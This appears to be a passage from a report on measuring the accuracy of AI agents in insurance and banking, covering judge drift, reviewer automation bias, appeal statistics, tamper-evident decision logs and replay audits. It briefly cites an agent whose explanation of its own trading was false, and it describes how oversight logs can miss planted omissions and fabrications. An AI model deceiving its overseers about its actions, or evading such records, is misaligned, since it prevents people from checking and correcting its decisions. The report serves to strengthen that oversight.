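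An average over all requests can hide a problem in one part of the work. In Li's experiments, separate monitors for each topic detected a loss of quality in just one topic, but a single monitor for all topics never did. The insurer should chart spinal surgery and knee scans separately, with stricter limits to allow for the larger number of charts.

An alarm may also mean that the judge has changed. Judges are usually models run by another company, which may update them without notice. Li's method keeps a fixed set of human-labeled cases, called anchors, and has the current judge regrade some of them at regular intervals. The agent cannot affect its scores on old cases, so a change in the anchors' scores means the judge has changed. When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, the method detected the change in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the system under test.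 When Li gave the judge a stricter prompt, the method identified the cause in 110 of 120 runs. Li tested the method on chatbot answers and, in a second test, on summaries, so the figures may differ for coverage decisions.

Anchors can't show how well the judge handles new kinds of request. If clinics begin to send a kind that the judge has always been bad at, its marks on the old cases will stay the same while its sensitivity on the new ones is poor, and only fresh expert labels would reveal the problem.

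### New versions and new prompts

In shadow running, the insurer tests a new version of its agent on live requests by recording the new version's decisions while issuing only the old version's. Every request is either approved or denied, so when the two versions differ, exactly one is right. Experts therefore need to check only those cases to find out which version is better.

If the two versions differ on 300 of 10,000 requests and the new one is right on 180 of those, it would have made 60 fewer errors, an improvement of 0.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 0.3 to 0.9. A comparison of two separate samples of 300 could not have detected so small a difference. But shadow running does not reveal the mistakes that both versions make, so the insurer still needs a random sample to estimate either version's error rate. Shadow running also cannot show how clinics would have answered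 the new version's requests for records, because those requests were never sent.

After a switch to a new version, the old error rate no longer applies, and the old figures for the judge may not apply either. Suppose the new version is also wrong on 6% of requests, but its errors are subtler and the judge catches only half of them. The flagged share falls from 9.5% to 7.7%, and the Rogan-Gladen correction with the old sensitivity gives an estimated error rate of 3.6%. The insurer would report that the update had cut errors by 40%, even though the actual error rate had not changed.

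A change on the provider's side can do the same, and so can a new prompt, since one added sentence may change how the agent reads every file. A small shift after an update may also be due to chance. When Adeniji and colleagues ran the same questions twice under identical conditions, gpt-oss-20b's answers changed between right and wrong on 8% of them. The insurer should record the exact model version and prompt behind every estimate, and start a new estimate when either changes. It could also return to full human review and relax it in stages, as Utah's prescription-renewal pilot does.

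The old labels are still partly useful if the experts recorded the right decision for each request, not just whether the agent was right. The insurer can then run the new version on the same 400 requests and score it the same day. But if its engineers used those requests to improve the prompt, the score will overstate the new version's accuracy, and the experts will have to label new requests.

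## Human review, overrides and appeals as evidence of error

Most insurers already have people checking their agent's denials. A clinician may review each denial before it goes out, and patients appeal some of the denials they receive. Each time a reviewer overrides the agent's decision or a patient wins an appeal, the agent may have made a mistake. The counts of overrides and successful appeals also depend on how carefully reviewers read and on which patients appeal, so they are not error rates. Managers are tempted to treat them as error rates because software counts both at no extra cost.

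### Why a low override rate is ambiguous

Suppose clinicians at the invented insurer review the month's 1,200 denials and override 60, or 5%. If they never override a correct denial, then

override rate = share of denials that are wrong × share of wrong denials that reviewers catch

Very different agents can produce the same 5%.

| | Wrong denials | Share caught | Overrides | Wrong denials sent out |
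|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better agent, attentive reviewers | 75 | 80% | 60 | 15 |
| Invented agent, inattentive reviewers | 400 | 15% | 60 | 340 |

The insurer's software records only the 60 overrides. A falling override rate is just as hard to interpret. If tired reviewers caught 10% of the wrong denials instead of 15%, the rate would drop to 3.3%, and a manager might conclude that the agent had improved.

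The rate also depends on how much work an override takes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system and corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra effort. If the insurer's software lets reviewers accept a denial with one click but requires a written justification for an override, it will probably record fewer overrides, whatever the quality of the denials.

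### How people respond to wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output and discount evidence against it. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested whether people's agreement with an AI reflects its quality. They gave 45 multiple-choice questions about food assistance to 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles. Thirty-one caseworkers worked alone, and the other 94 saw suggestions from a simulated chatbot whose accuracy the researchers set at levels from 53% to 100%.

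The caseworkers reported following about 70% of the suggestions, with no significant difference between good and bad chatbots. Their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy were almost unrelated to its real accuracy (correlation 0.04). Seeing a wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points on average, compared with participants who answered the same questions without one. On easy questions, accuracy fell from 75% to about 30%.

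Caseworkers also rejected good advice. Even with a chatbot that was always right, they answered only 65% of the hard questions correctly. An override is therefore weak evidence that the AI was wrong until someone checks it. The researchers had chosen difficult questions, and 37% of participants failed an attention check, so the figures may not apply to experienced staff reviewing familiar cases.

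Training does not stop doctors from being misled by wrong AI advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Each diagnosed six written cases with optional recommendations from GPT-4o, which about 70% of participants used, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20).

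*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later trial of a remedy, in which 72 doctors worked through six cases with ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three. Half also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a coloured light based on three other models' ratings. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other doctors (interval 1.4 to 13.9). An insurer could add such a light to its review screen, but models tend to make the same mistakes, so the light may be green on the denials that most need attention.

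Citations can make a wrong answer more persuasive. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 doctors answer questions about skin disease, then showed them an AI's answer with its sources and let them revise. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in 48 decisions, the doctor's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong. In those cases, doctors kept their correct answer in only 8 of 23 decisions when they thought a source supported the AI's answer, compared with 23 of 25 when no source seemed to support it. The researchers did not assign the citations at random, so part of the gap may arise because the supported answers were more plausible to begin with. Still, reviewers may check an agent's denial less carefully than they should when it quotes the policy.

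Published rates of automation bias can differ widely because researchers divide by different totals. The doctors in that study gave up a correct answer in 17 of the 48 decisions where the AI wrongly contradicted it, which is 35%. Across all 736 decisions, they changed a right answer to a wrong one 23 times, which is 3%. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) also divides by all assessments. Wrong AI advice led pathologists to reverse a correct judgement in 38 of 560, or 7%, and time pressure did not make this more frequent. An insurer that wants to know how well its reviewers protect patients needs to divide by only the cases where the agent was wrong.

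Experience appears to help people resist bad AI advice, at least in some settings. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a university account of a study of nearly 800 people published in August 2026, reports that primary care doctors' accuracy in diagnosing skin disease stayed about the same when an AI gave them bad advice with a convincing explanation, while laypeople's accuracy fell by about 21%. But the doctors, too, deferred more to the AI when they saw its answer before forming their own.

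The experiment most like reviewing an agent's finished work comes from programming. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete six short tasks with a coding agent. The instructions warned participants that the visible checks covered only basic functions. In two tasks, the agent's code passed those checks but broke a requirement. Participants resolved 28 of the 71 hidden defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

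Time spent was a better sign than confidence that a participant had resolved the hidden defect. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. An insurer can look for reviews that were too short for anyone to have read the file, but a long review may only mean that the reviewer took a break. Better displays may not make reviews more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that a new way of showing an agent's trace helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy.

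### Testing the reviewers

An insurer can investigate why its override rate is low by having some reviewers decide from the file alone before they see the agent's decision. Suppose it tests this on 100 denials that experts have already found to be wrong. Reviewers who see the agent's decision first uphold 85 of the denials, while those who see only the file deny 25 of the same requests.

Those 25 are errors that people would make without the agent, perhaps because the policy is confusing. The other 60 result from seeing the agent's answer. *From Text to Trust* (2025) used a baseline of this kind, calculating how often people who never saw an AI's recommendations would have agreed with its wrong ones. Without the baseline, the insurer would blame all 85 errors on inattention and might retrain its staff when it should rewrite part of the policy.

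Reviewers take longer to decide a case before seeing the agent's decision than to approve a finished one, so the insurer may ask them to decide first only on a random sample. The insurer also has to store the reviewer's first answer. If the software keeps only the final one, a reviewer who approved a request and then switched to the agent's denial looks the same as one who agreed with the denial from the start.

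A second method has two reviewers work on the same cases without seeing each other's answers or the agent's. Suppose they review 300 denials, and a senior clinician confirms the errors they report. Reviewer A found 60 wrong denials, reviewer B found 50, and 30 were on both lists. A therefore caught 30 of B's 50, or 60%. If A catches 60% of all wrong denials, the total is

60 × 50 / 30 = 100

Together the reviewers found 80 of an estimated 100 wrong denials, so both missed about 20. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake similarly, by counting how many fish from one catch turn up in the next. The calculation assumes that a reviewer is equally likely to find an error whether or not the other reviewer found it. In practice, both will tend to catch the obvious errors and miss the subtle ones, which increases the overlap between their lists and lowers the estimate. If 40 errors were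 on both lists, the formula would give a total of only 75, so the insurer should treat the result as a probable minimum.

The insurer can also plant known errors in the review queue. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends doing this and tracking how many of the planted errors reviewers catch, alongside the override rate. Suppose the insurer mixes 100 wrong denials into the month's queue and reviewers override 15. If they catch real errors at the same rate, their 60 genuine overrides imply 60 / 0.15 = 400 wrong denials. A true detection rate anywhere from 9% to 23% is consistent with catching 15 in 100, so the number of wrong denials could be between about 260 and 650. Even 260 is well above the better agent's 75, so the insurer can rule that agent out.

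The result depends on which errors the insurer plants. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants resolved between 8% and 75% of the hidden defects, depending on the task. An insurer that plants only glaring errors will overrate its reviewers, so it should copy the kinds of mistake found in its expert samples. It should also count false alarms, meaning correct denials that reviewers override, as it should when testing an automated checker. Its software must remove the planted cases before any letter reaches a patient.

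Reviewers may be more careful when they know they are being tested, and the effect may not last. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The samples are small, but they give some reason to plant a few errors every week instead of running one large test a year.

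### What appeals leave out

Suppose that in another month the reviewers override nothing, and all 1,200 denials go out. Patients appeal 100 of them, and the insurer overturns 80. A third of all the denials are wrong, but the overturn rate is 80% because the appeals come mostly from people with a strong case or a doctor willing to argue it.

If all 80 reversals corrected errors, the other 320 wrong denials stand. The insurer cannot see them in its appeal data, which has the same gap as a lender's repayment records. From the appeals alone, the insurer can conclude only that between 80 and 1,180 of its denials were wrong, or 7% to 98%.

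The overturn rate can also fall without the agent making fewer errors. If the insurer made appeals easier but kept the same agent, patients might appeal 300 denials and win 150. The overturn rate would fall from 80% to 50%, even though nearly twice as many patients had got the cover they were owed. An insurer could also lower the rate by rejecting more valid appeals.

A reversal can also result from paperwork that arrived late, and a denial may be upheld only because the person hearing the appeal misread the policy in the same way the agent did.

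### American appeal figures

The most detailed recent figures for Medicare Advantage come from KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, which counted 4.1 million full or partial denials, 7.7% of all decisions. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of those. That is about 470,000 appeals and 380,000 reversals, so known reversals make up 9% of all denials. The other 3.6 million denials were not reviewed on appeal.

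*Where prior authorization stands*, from Becker's, gives KFF's 2025 figures for three kinds of insurer. Medicare Advantage plans denied 12% of requests and reversed 67% of the denials appealed. Managed-care plans in Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, denied 14% and reversed 47% of the denials appealed. Insurers on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces denied 18% and reversed 43% of the denials appealed. The lower reversal rate does not show that marketplace insurers make fewer errors. The 2025 figures come from a new set of insurers' reports, so the rise in Medicare Advantage's denial rate from 7.7% to 12% may partly reflect a change in counting.

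A review of random cases gives a better estimate of the error rate than appeals do. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department published a review of 250 randomly selected prior-authorisation denials that 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers had issued in one week of June 2019. Its reviewers concluded that 13% of such denials were of requests that met Medicare's coverage rules. This is far below any of the reversal rates on appeal, but it applies to all denials rather than only those appealed. If the same share had held in 2024, about 530,000 denials would have been wrong, more than the number appealed. The review reflects how insurers made decisions before the current generation of AI.

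### The lawsuit over nH Predict

In public debate, people can easily present a reversal rate as an "error rate". nH Predict, a tool used by the insurer UnitedHealth, predicts how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital and gives a target date for discharge. In 2023 patients' families sued, alleging that UnitedHealth used the tool to cut off care wrongly. According to the Wisconsin Law Journal (2025), they allege that the tool has a 90% error rate and that UnitedHealth knew this. The complaint based the figure on denials reversed on appeal, so even if it is accurate, it covers only the denials that people contested and would not show that the tool was wrong about 90% of patients.

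The families also allege that UnitedHealth set targets to keep staff following the tool's predictions. The news outlet STAT had reported on internal documents with a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the projected days, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*. UnitedHealth says the tool is only a guide. If such a target existed, a low override rate would be weak evidence that the tool was accurate, because staff would have had a reason to follow it even when they disagreed.

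No court had ruled on these allegations by early September 2026. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed several claims but let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith, as Becker's reported in *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*. The contract claim concerns who made the decisions. Chipman and Graham (2026), in *AI in insurance coverage decisions*, explain that UnitedHealth's plan documents promised that clinicians would make them. The families could therefore win that claim without proving any error rate.

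Law360's summary of the case reports that in March 2026 the judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over internal records on whether it had designed the tool to override doctors' judgement. The records may include evidence that appeals cannot supply, such as how often staff departed from a prediction. The two sides were still preparing evidence on 1 September, when the court moved the deadline for the families' expert witnesses to 14 October, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026).

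### What WISeR measures and pays for

In the WISeR pilot, reversals affect what the reviewing companies earn from the requests they turn down. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) sets the payment for each qualifying denial:

payment = average Medicare spending on the treatment × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

The discount is the share of claims for that treatment that Medicare denied as medically unnecessary in 2025, so companies are not paid for savings Medicare was already making. The quality multiplier is 100% for a company that earns at least 85% of the available quality points, 95% for one that earns 60% to 84%, and 90% for one that earns less than 60%. For a treatment that costs $10,000 with a discount of 10%, a company in the top tier would receive $2,250 for a denial, and one in the bottom tier would receive $2,025.

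A difference of $225 is a weak incentive to be accurate, but companies have others. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* says that the agency audits whether decisions match Medicare's coverage criteria, measures how quickly companies decide, and can withhold payment from a poor performer or remove it from the programme. A company also gets nothing for a denial if it reverses the decision when the doctor resubmits the request, or if an appeal overturns it, and must return any money already paid. Doctors can resubmit as often as they like, and the company pays for each review.

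Under these rules, a denial counts as correct for payment purposes unless someone gets it reversed. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that an appeal is possible only after the doctor has provided the treatment and submitted a claim. Patients who give up after a denial never reach that stage, nor do doctors who will not risk working unpaid. If a WISeR company had the invented insurer's record, with 80 of 400 wrong denials reversed, it could collect payment on the other 320. Only the audits could reveal those errors, so the audits' value depends on whether CMS draws cases at random and includes uncontested denials.

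### Michigan's review of cases nobody had appealed

An older case shows how many uncontested decisions can be wrong. In 2013 Michigan began using an automated system called MiDAS to search unemployment claims for fraud. MiDAS was not an AI agent, but its accusations had legal force, and it ran without human backup from October 2013 to August 2015, according to Government Technology.

The number of fraud findings had risen sharply, which could have looked like success in routine figures. People had 30 days to contest a finding, after which the state could take up to four times the disputed amount from their wages or tax refunds. Michigan Public (2016) reported that, according to the state's auditor, only 8% of appealed findings were upheld and many of the accused had never received a notice. The appeal results were a strong warning, but they could not show how many uncontested findings were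 wrong.

The state then reviewed 22,427 of about 53,600 cases and found an error rate of 93% among those the system had decided automatically, the Associated Press (2017) reported. A further review covered more than 62,000 people who had received a fraud penalty and not appealed. Michigan reversed about 44,000 of those penalties, or 70%, and refunded $20.8 million, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017). Some victims waited nearly nine years for a separate $20 million settlement, the University of Michigan (2024) reported.

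Government Technology reported that staff had done some of the work on about 28,000 of the fraud findings, and that the error rate among these was lower but still significant.

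## Records that let a decision be reconstructed and replayed

Michigan learned how many of its fraud findings were wrong by reviewing individual cases. Anyone who reviews an agent's decisions the same way, perhaps years later, has only the records that were kept. Ren and colleagues propose a test for those records: a reviewer should be able to use them alone to reconstruct one decision, including its inputs, the material the agent retrieved, its tool calls, its output and anything a human did. The agent's own explanation is not enough, because it may be false, as it was in the insider-trading experiment. None of the trading studies that Ren and colleagues surveyed passes the test, and the closest ones record three of the five elements.

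Debugging logs are also not enough to reconstruct a decision. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) notes that a tool history may show that an agent sent a message, but not which request authorised the recipient or which policy permitted it.

### What a decision record contains

In the earlier example, the invented insurer's agent refused a back scan over a missing sixth week of physiotherapy. A full record of that denial might look like this.

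| Field | Entry for this denial | Who or what writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and sources | Scan request and physiotherapy notes from the clinic, received 13 April, 8:52 | Document system |
| Retrieved material | Back-scan rule and claims history, with the search terms | Policy and claims databases |
| Model and settings | Exact model version, prompt version, sampling settings | Software that runs the agent |
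| Rules in force | Back-scan policy, version 7, clause 3: six weeks | Policy database |
| Actions | Asked the clinic for missing records, 13 April, 9:00; no reply | Mail system |
| Authorisation | A named clinician released this letter, 15 April, 10:00 | Sign-in server |
| Human changes | The clinician corrected the clinic's address | Review software |
| Confirmed result | Letter left 15 April, 10:30; claim status "denied" | Mail and claims systems |
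| Stated reason | Five of six weeks completed | The agent |

Only the last row relies on the agent's own account. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) includes the policy version in its minimal record. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) adds the clauses behind the decision, so that an auditor can trace a disputed denial to the clause responsible.

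The search terms matter because the same tool calls can return different evidence. *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) describes an agent that handled the same data error three times. Each time, it made the same four tool calls in the same order and escalated. In one run it phrased a search differently and found no history, while in the other two it found an entry summarising 50 earlier cases. The three runs would look identical in a log that recorded only tool names.

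Researchers disagree about whether to keep the agent's written reasoning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends logging it, including plans the agent rejected. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) leaves it out because it varies between models and raises privacy concerns, and because the model's provider may forbid customers to log it. The insurer has good reason to keep it where possible, since it sometimes shows that the agent misread something.

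### Five conditions for an audit

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) represents the verdict an auditor must reach about one past action as V = (s, c, ν, r, σ) and matches each of the five parts to a condition that the records must meet.

| Part of the verdict | Condition | A failure at the invented insurer |
|---|---|---|
| s: what the agent did | Action recoverability | The log notes a search of the claims history but not the search terms |
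| c: the context | Lifecycle coverage | The log omits an earlier draft that the clinician rejected |
| ν: whether it complied with a stated policy | Policy checkability | The record gives no time for the clinician's review |
| r: who or what was responsible | Responsibility attribution | The log names the agent but not the outside tool that misread the notes |
| σ: what protects the evidence | Evidence integrity | IT staff can edit the log without leaving a mark |

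Most of the conditions have one measure for whether evidence exists and another for how good or extensive it is. For action recoverability, coverage is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log, and fidelity is the share of necessary fields that survive for those actions. If the agent took 20 relevant actions and the log lists all of them with two of five necessary fields each, coverage is 100% and fidelity is 40%. Evidence integrity has four levels. The lowest is a log that anyone can change unnoticed, and above it are logs that only accept additions, hash-chained logs, and signed logs. In a hash chain, each entry includes a digital fingerprint of the one before, so changing an old entry breaks the chain.

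Nian and colleagues tested three pieces of this framework separately. They scanned the code of six open-source agent projects and got 617 security findings, 64% of them about tools that accept unchecked input from the model. These findings are only indirect evidence about record-keeping, because they concern security flaws rather than missing records. The scanner can also raise many false alarms. On another project, automated sorting dismissed 615 of its 680 findings.

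The second test used a program that checks each tool call before it runs and signs a record of the call. The program added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, blocked all 48 attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. It recorded which agent acted but not the full chain of delegation behind the action.

In the third test, the logs were missing, but the researchers had hidden a statistical pattern in each agent's writing that let them attribute 82% to 87% of a jointly written text to the right agent. In a harder version without any agent identifiers, they attributed 22% to 24% correctly. All three tests used the researchers' own tools, and none audited a working system from start to finish. The second test is good evidence that recording is practical, but whether the five conditions are enough for a real audit remains untested.

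### When a missing field makes a denial undecidable

Nian and colleagues also prove that if a policy rule depends on a field missing from all the relevant records, nobody can tell from the records whether the agent obeyed the rule, no matter how many other events the log contains.

Suppose the patient appeals the denied scan in July. By then the database holds only the policy's current text, which requires four weeks of physiotherapy, and nobody recorded when the requirement changed or which version applied on 15 April. The denial was right if the six-week rule was still in force that day and wrong if the four-week rule had replaced it. The physiotherapy notes, the letter and the clinician's release would be the same either way. The letter cites six weeks, but the agent may have read an outdated copy. The insurer might approve the scan on appeal, but it cannot find out whether the original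 decision was correct.

A missing field can also make a procedural check give the wrong answer. The program that tested the insurer's denials earlier would fail any denial without a recorded clinician's review, even if the review took place. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, shows why such a check needs a third result, "undecidable", besides pass and fail. In a constructed case, a firm's policy requires a person to approve every email with an attachment that its agent sends outside the firm. For one email, the approval log is complete and contains no approval, so the agent broke the policy. For another, the firm lost the log covering the hour the email was sent while moving its storage, so the verdict is "undecidable". The auditor should report the lost log as a separate fault.

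Before treating a missing review as a violation, an insurer has to establish that its review log is complete for the relevant period. A single unreviewed denial disproves the claim that clinicians review every denial, but supporting that claim requires evidence that no denial is missing from the records. As Zhao points out, the EU's AI Act requires automatic logs from high-risk systems but does not specify which records would settle a particular claim.

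### Logs with missing entries

A hash chain can pass its check even after a database crash erases the newest entries, because the remaining ones still link together correctly. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested a system that saves a record of each permission before it lets an agent act. In 70 runs with crashes, network failures and full disks, the system returned no decision without a record. When Shaw let the database confirm entries before writing them to disk, crashes erased the records of seven decisions in five runs, and every chain still passed its check.

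The agent's software may also fail to write an entry. *Hearsay* (2026) reports that in all sixteen agent frameworks examined, only the software running the agent wrote the record. Zhao describes an experiment in which a hash chain over such a record detected none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the software detected all 28.

The insurer's mail system already keeps a list, outside the agent's control, of every letter sent. Comparing it with the agent's log would expose letters that the agent never logged and logged denials that never went out. The second kind can be common when systems are under strain. During Shaw's tests, 4,548 recorded decisions arrived after the software waiting for them had timed out.

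### Replaying a sample of decisions

To replay a decision, an auditor reruns the recorded case from its stored inputs and checks whether the result is the same. Ren and colleagues propose an audit test in which auditors replay a sample of past decisions and report how often the results match and why any differ. The records would be good enough if an auditor could reproduce each sampled decision, or explain the difference, without consulting the agent's account. Nobody has established what match rate to expect from a well-run agent.

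Suppose the insurer replays 200 randomly chosen denials and 186 are denied again, a match rate of 93%. It then replays each of the other 14 cases ten times.

| What the ten replays show | Cases | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| A mixture of denials and approvals | 8 | Random variation |
| Approval every time, with a newer model than the recorded one | 4 | A changed model |
| Approval every time, with pages in the file that arrived after the denial | 2 | Changed data |

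Only the first row is about how repeatable the agent was when it made the decisions. To separate the rows, the insurer needed the recorded model version and the arrival time of each document.

Some variation in a model's answers comes from choosing words at random. Fixing the random seed, the number that starts the sequence of random choices, removes this variation. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains why answers can differ even with the randomness turned off. A provider's servers process many customers' requests together in batches. The size of a batch can change the order in which the computer adds numbers, and rounding then gives slightly different totals, which can change a word in the answer. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) adds that users often cannot control the hardware. Engineers can prevent this variation. According to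 *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the company Thinking Machines Lab got identical outputs from a small model 1,000 times in a row, but throughput fell by about 61.5%. An insurer that rents its model may not be able to make this change.

The insurer also often cannot control whether the model changes, because the provider may withdraw the old version. Preventing changes to the data is easier. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, distinguishes a live rerun, in which the agent consults current databases, from a controlled replay against a frozen copy. Saving only the query results from the first run is not enough, because the agent may make a different query during the replay.

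Any repeatability result has to include the number of replays. An agent that gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time will give the same answer in all three of three runs in 73% of cases, but in all eight of eight runs in only 43%. Ren and colleagues cite repeatability of 50% to 96% for leading models, but those figures come from an earlier version of *Replayable Financial Agents* that included a third task. Khatchadourian has since dropped that task because its totals and labels were inconsistent. In the current version, older hosted models repeated their decision in all three runs on 64% to 94% of cases.

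For *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian ran GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 three times each on 100 synthetic finance cases. On average, 95% and 94% of runs, respectively, reached the most common decision for the case, but only 52% and 45% followed the most common path when the comparison included search terms and results. Some of those differences are harmless, such as a reworded note to a colleague. An auditor would have to read the paths to learn whether an agent had skipped a check the rules require.

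### Why a match does not show correctness

If an agent consistently misreads its input, such as by taking "six sessions" to mean six weeks, every replay will match the original decision despite the error. Khatchadourian measured how much repeatability and correctness can differ by having two AI systems judge 108 invented banking situations, three times each. The systems decided whether to allow an action, block it or send it for review, and written rules determined the right answer.

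| | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that agreed with the system's most common one | 93.1% | 98.7% |
| Verdicts that were right | 82.6% | 54.5% |
| Situations with the same wrong verdict all three times | 9 | 46 |

An auditor who ranked the systems by match rate would choose the worse one. Some of the errors were mix-ups between "block" and "review", both of which stop the action, but system C also blocked 40 of 107 permitted requests.

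The match rate can be high even when the log is missing entries. Khatchadourian deleted the same tool calls from every copy of a set of records, and the copies still agreed perfectly. Comparing them with a second log, made as each tool finished, revealed every deletion.

A mismatch also doesn't show that the original decision was wrong. An expert has to read the file to find out, as when two versions of an agent disagree. Mismatches still help in choosing which files experts should read, since they often occur in cases where the agent could easily have decided differently.

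### The cost of keeping everything

Keeping full records takes little time or storage. Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder adds 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. If the invented agent took 30 recorded steps on each of its 10,000 monthly requests, its records would take up about 154 megabytes a month, not counting the documents themselves. Shaw's system, running on a laptop, could handle a median of 58.5 decisions a second for one customer. At that rate, it would process the insurer's 300,000 monthly steps in less than an hour and a half. A busy trading firm might reach that rate. An agent that refuses to act without a record also stops when the database fails, which could delay an urgent request.

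Privacy is a more serious problem. *Separating Disclosure from Authorization* (2026) points out that a tamper-evident log collects the most sensitive data in the part of the system where it is hardest to delete. Storing only cryptographic fingerprints of the data would protect patients, but then no program could check the contents against a rule. Encrypting the data instead would leave the key with the company being audited.

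*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends recording which document the agent retrieved without copying its text. It recommends keeping full content only for certain cases, such as denials and cases sent for review, and deleting that content sooner than the rest of the record. It also warns that a company that logs everything may have to hand it all over in a lawsuit. However, the same log may be the best evidence available to a patient contesting a denial.

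The insurer could follow most of this advice with two changes. First, if a record only points to a document, the document system must keep the version the agent read, because a fingerprint can prove that a file has changed but cannot restore the old text. Second, the insurer should keep full content for a random sample of approvals as well as for denials, because otherwise it could never replay a wrong approval. It has to draw that sample when the agent decides, before the content is gone.

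Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each stored event with its own key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand can read only those three. This protection depends on the insurer agreeing to release keys individually, because anyone who obtained the key for a whole batch, for example through a subpoena, could read everything in it.

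## What regulators require to be measured

Whether a firm has to make any of these measurements depends on who supervises it and what its agent decides. Binding laws tend to require accuracy without stating how to measure it. Supervisors' guidance describes measurement in more detail, but firms can often depart from it without penalty. In American banking, the most detailed guidance excludes AI agents.

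### American bank guidance before and after April 2026

For fifteen years, American banks used SR 11-7, a letter issued in 2011 by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. It covered model risk, the risk of harm from decisions based on a wrong or misused model. Banks were to check whether a model's design, assumptions and data suited its purpose (conceptual soundness), monitor the model in use, and compare its predictions with what happened (outcomes analysis). If a model predicted that 3% of a group of borrowers would default, for example, the bank counted how many did. People who had not built the model were generally to do this work, and banks were to review every model at least once a year.

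On 17 April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the letter and several related documents, including a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the three kinds of check. However, Domino, a software vendor, notes that the interval between reviews now depends on risk instead of defaulting to a year.

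The new guidance contains no error rate, metric or sample size. Banks set their own "established performance thresholds", and may need to adjust or rebuild a model if outcomes analysis shows results outside them. Banks normally validate a model before first using it, but a bank with an urgent need can start sooner if it limits the model or monitors it more closely. The people who challenge a model need expertise, independence and enough standing in the bank to force a change. Internal auditors judge whether the process is rigorous. A bank that buys a model still has to validate it, even if the vendor keeps the code secret. The guidance doesn't require banks to publish the results, but examiners can ask for them.

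Failing to follow the guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism", but supervisors can still act if poor management of models leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

A footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Many agents might have been excluded even without the footnote, because the guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that turns data into quantitative estimates. A decision to refuse a loan may not count as such an estimate, although a credit score does. The definition also excludes software that follows fixed rules with no statistical or economic theory behind them, so it would not cover code that checks an agent's procedure.

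Agents are still subject to the general duty to manage risk, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, the OCC promised a request for information on banks' use of generative and agentic AI "in the near future". The request was still only planned on 9 July, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

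A bank could choose to apply the guidance to a lending agent, but its outcomes analysis would cover only the borrowers the agent accepted, a limitation known as the selective labels problem. The guidance lets the method depend on the available data, so an agent that turned away many good applicants could still meet the bank's thresholds.

### What bank examiners ask about agents

*Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that examiners had begun to ask about AI in routine examinations by June 2026. In September, the umbrella group for state regulators, which supervise about 79% of American banks, published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026).

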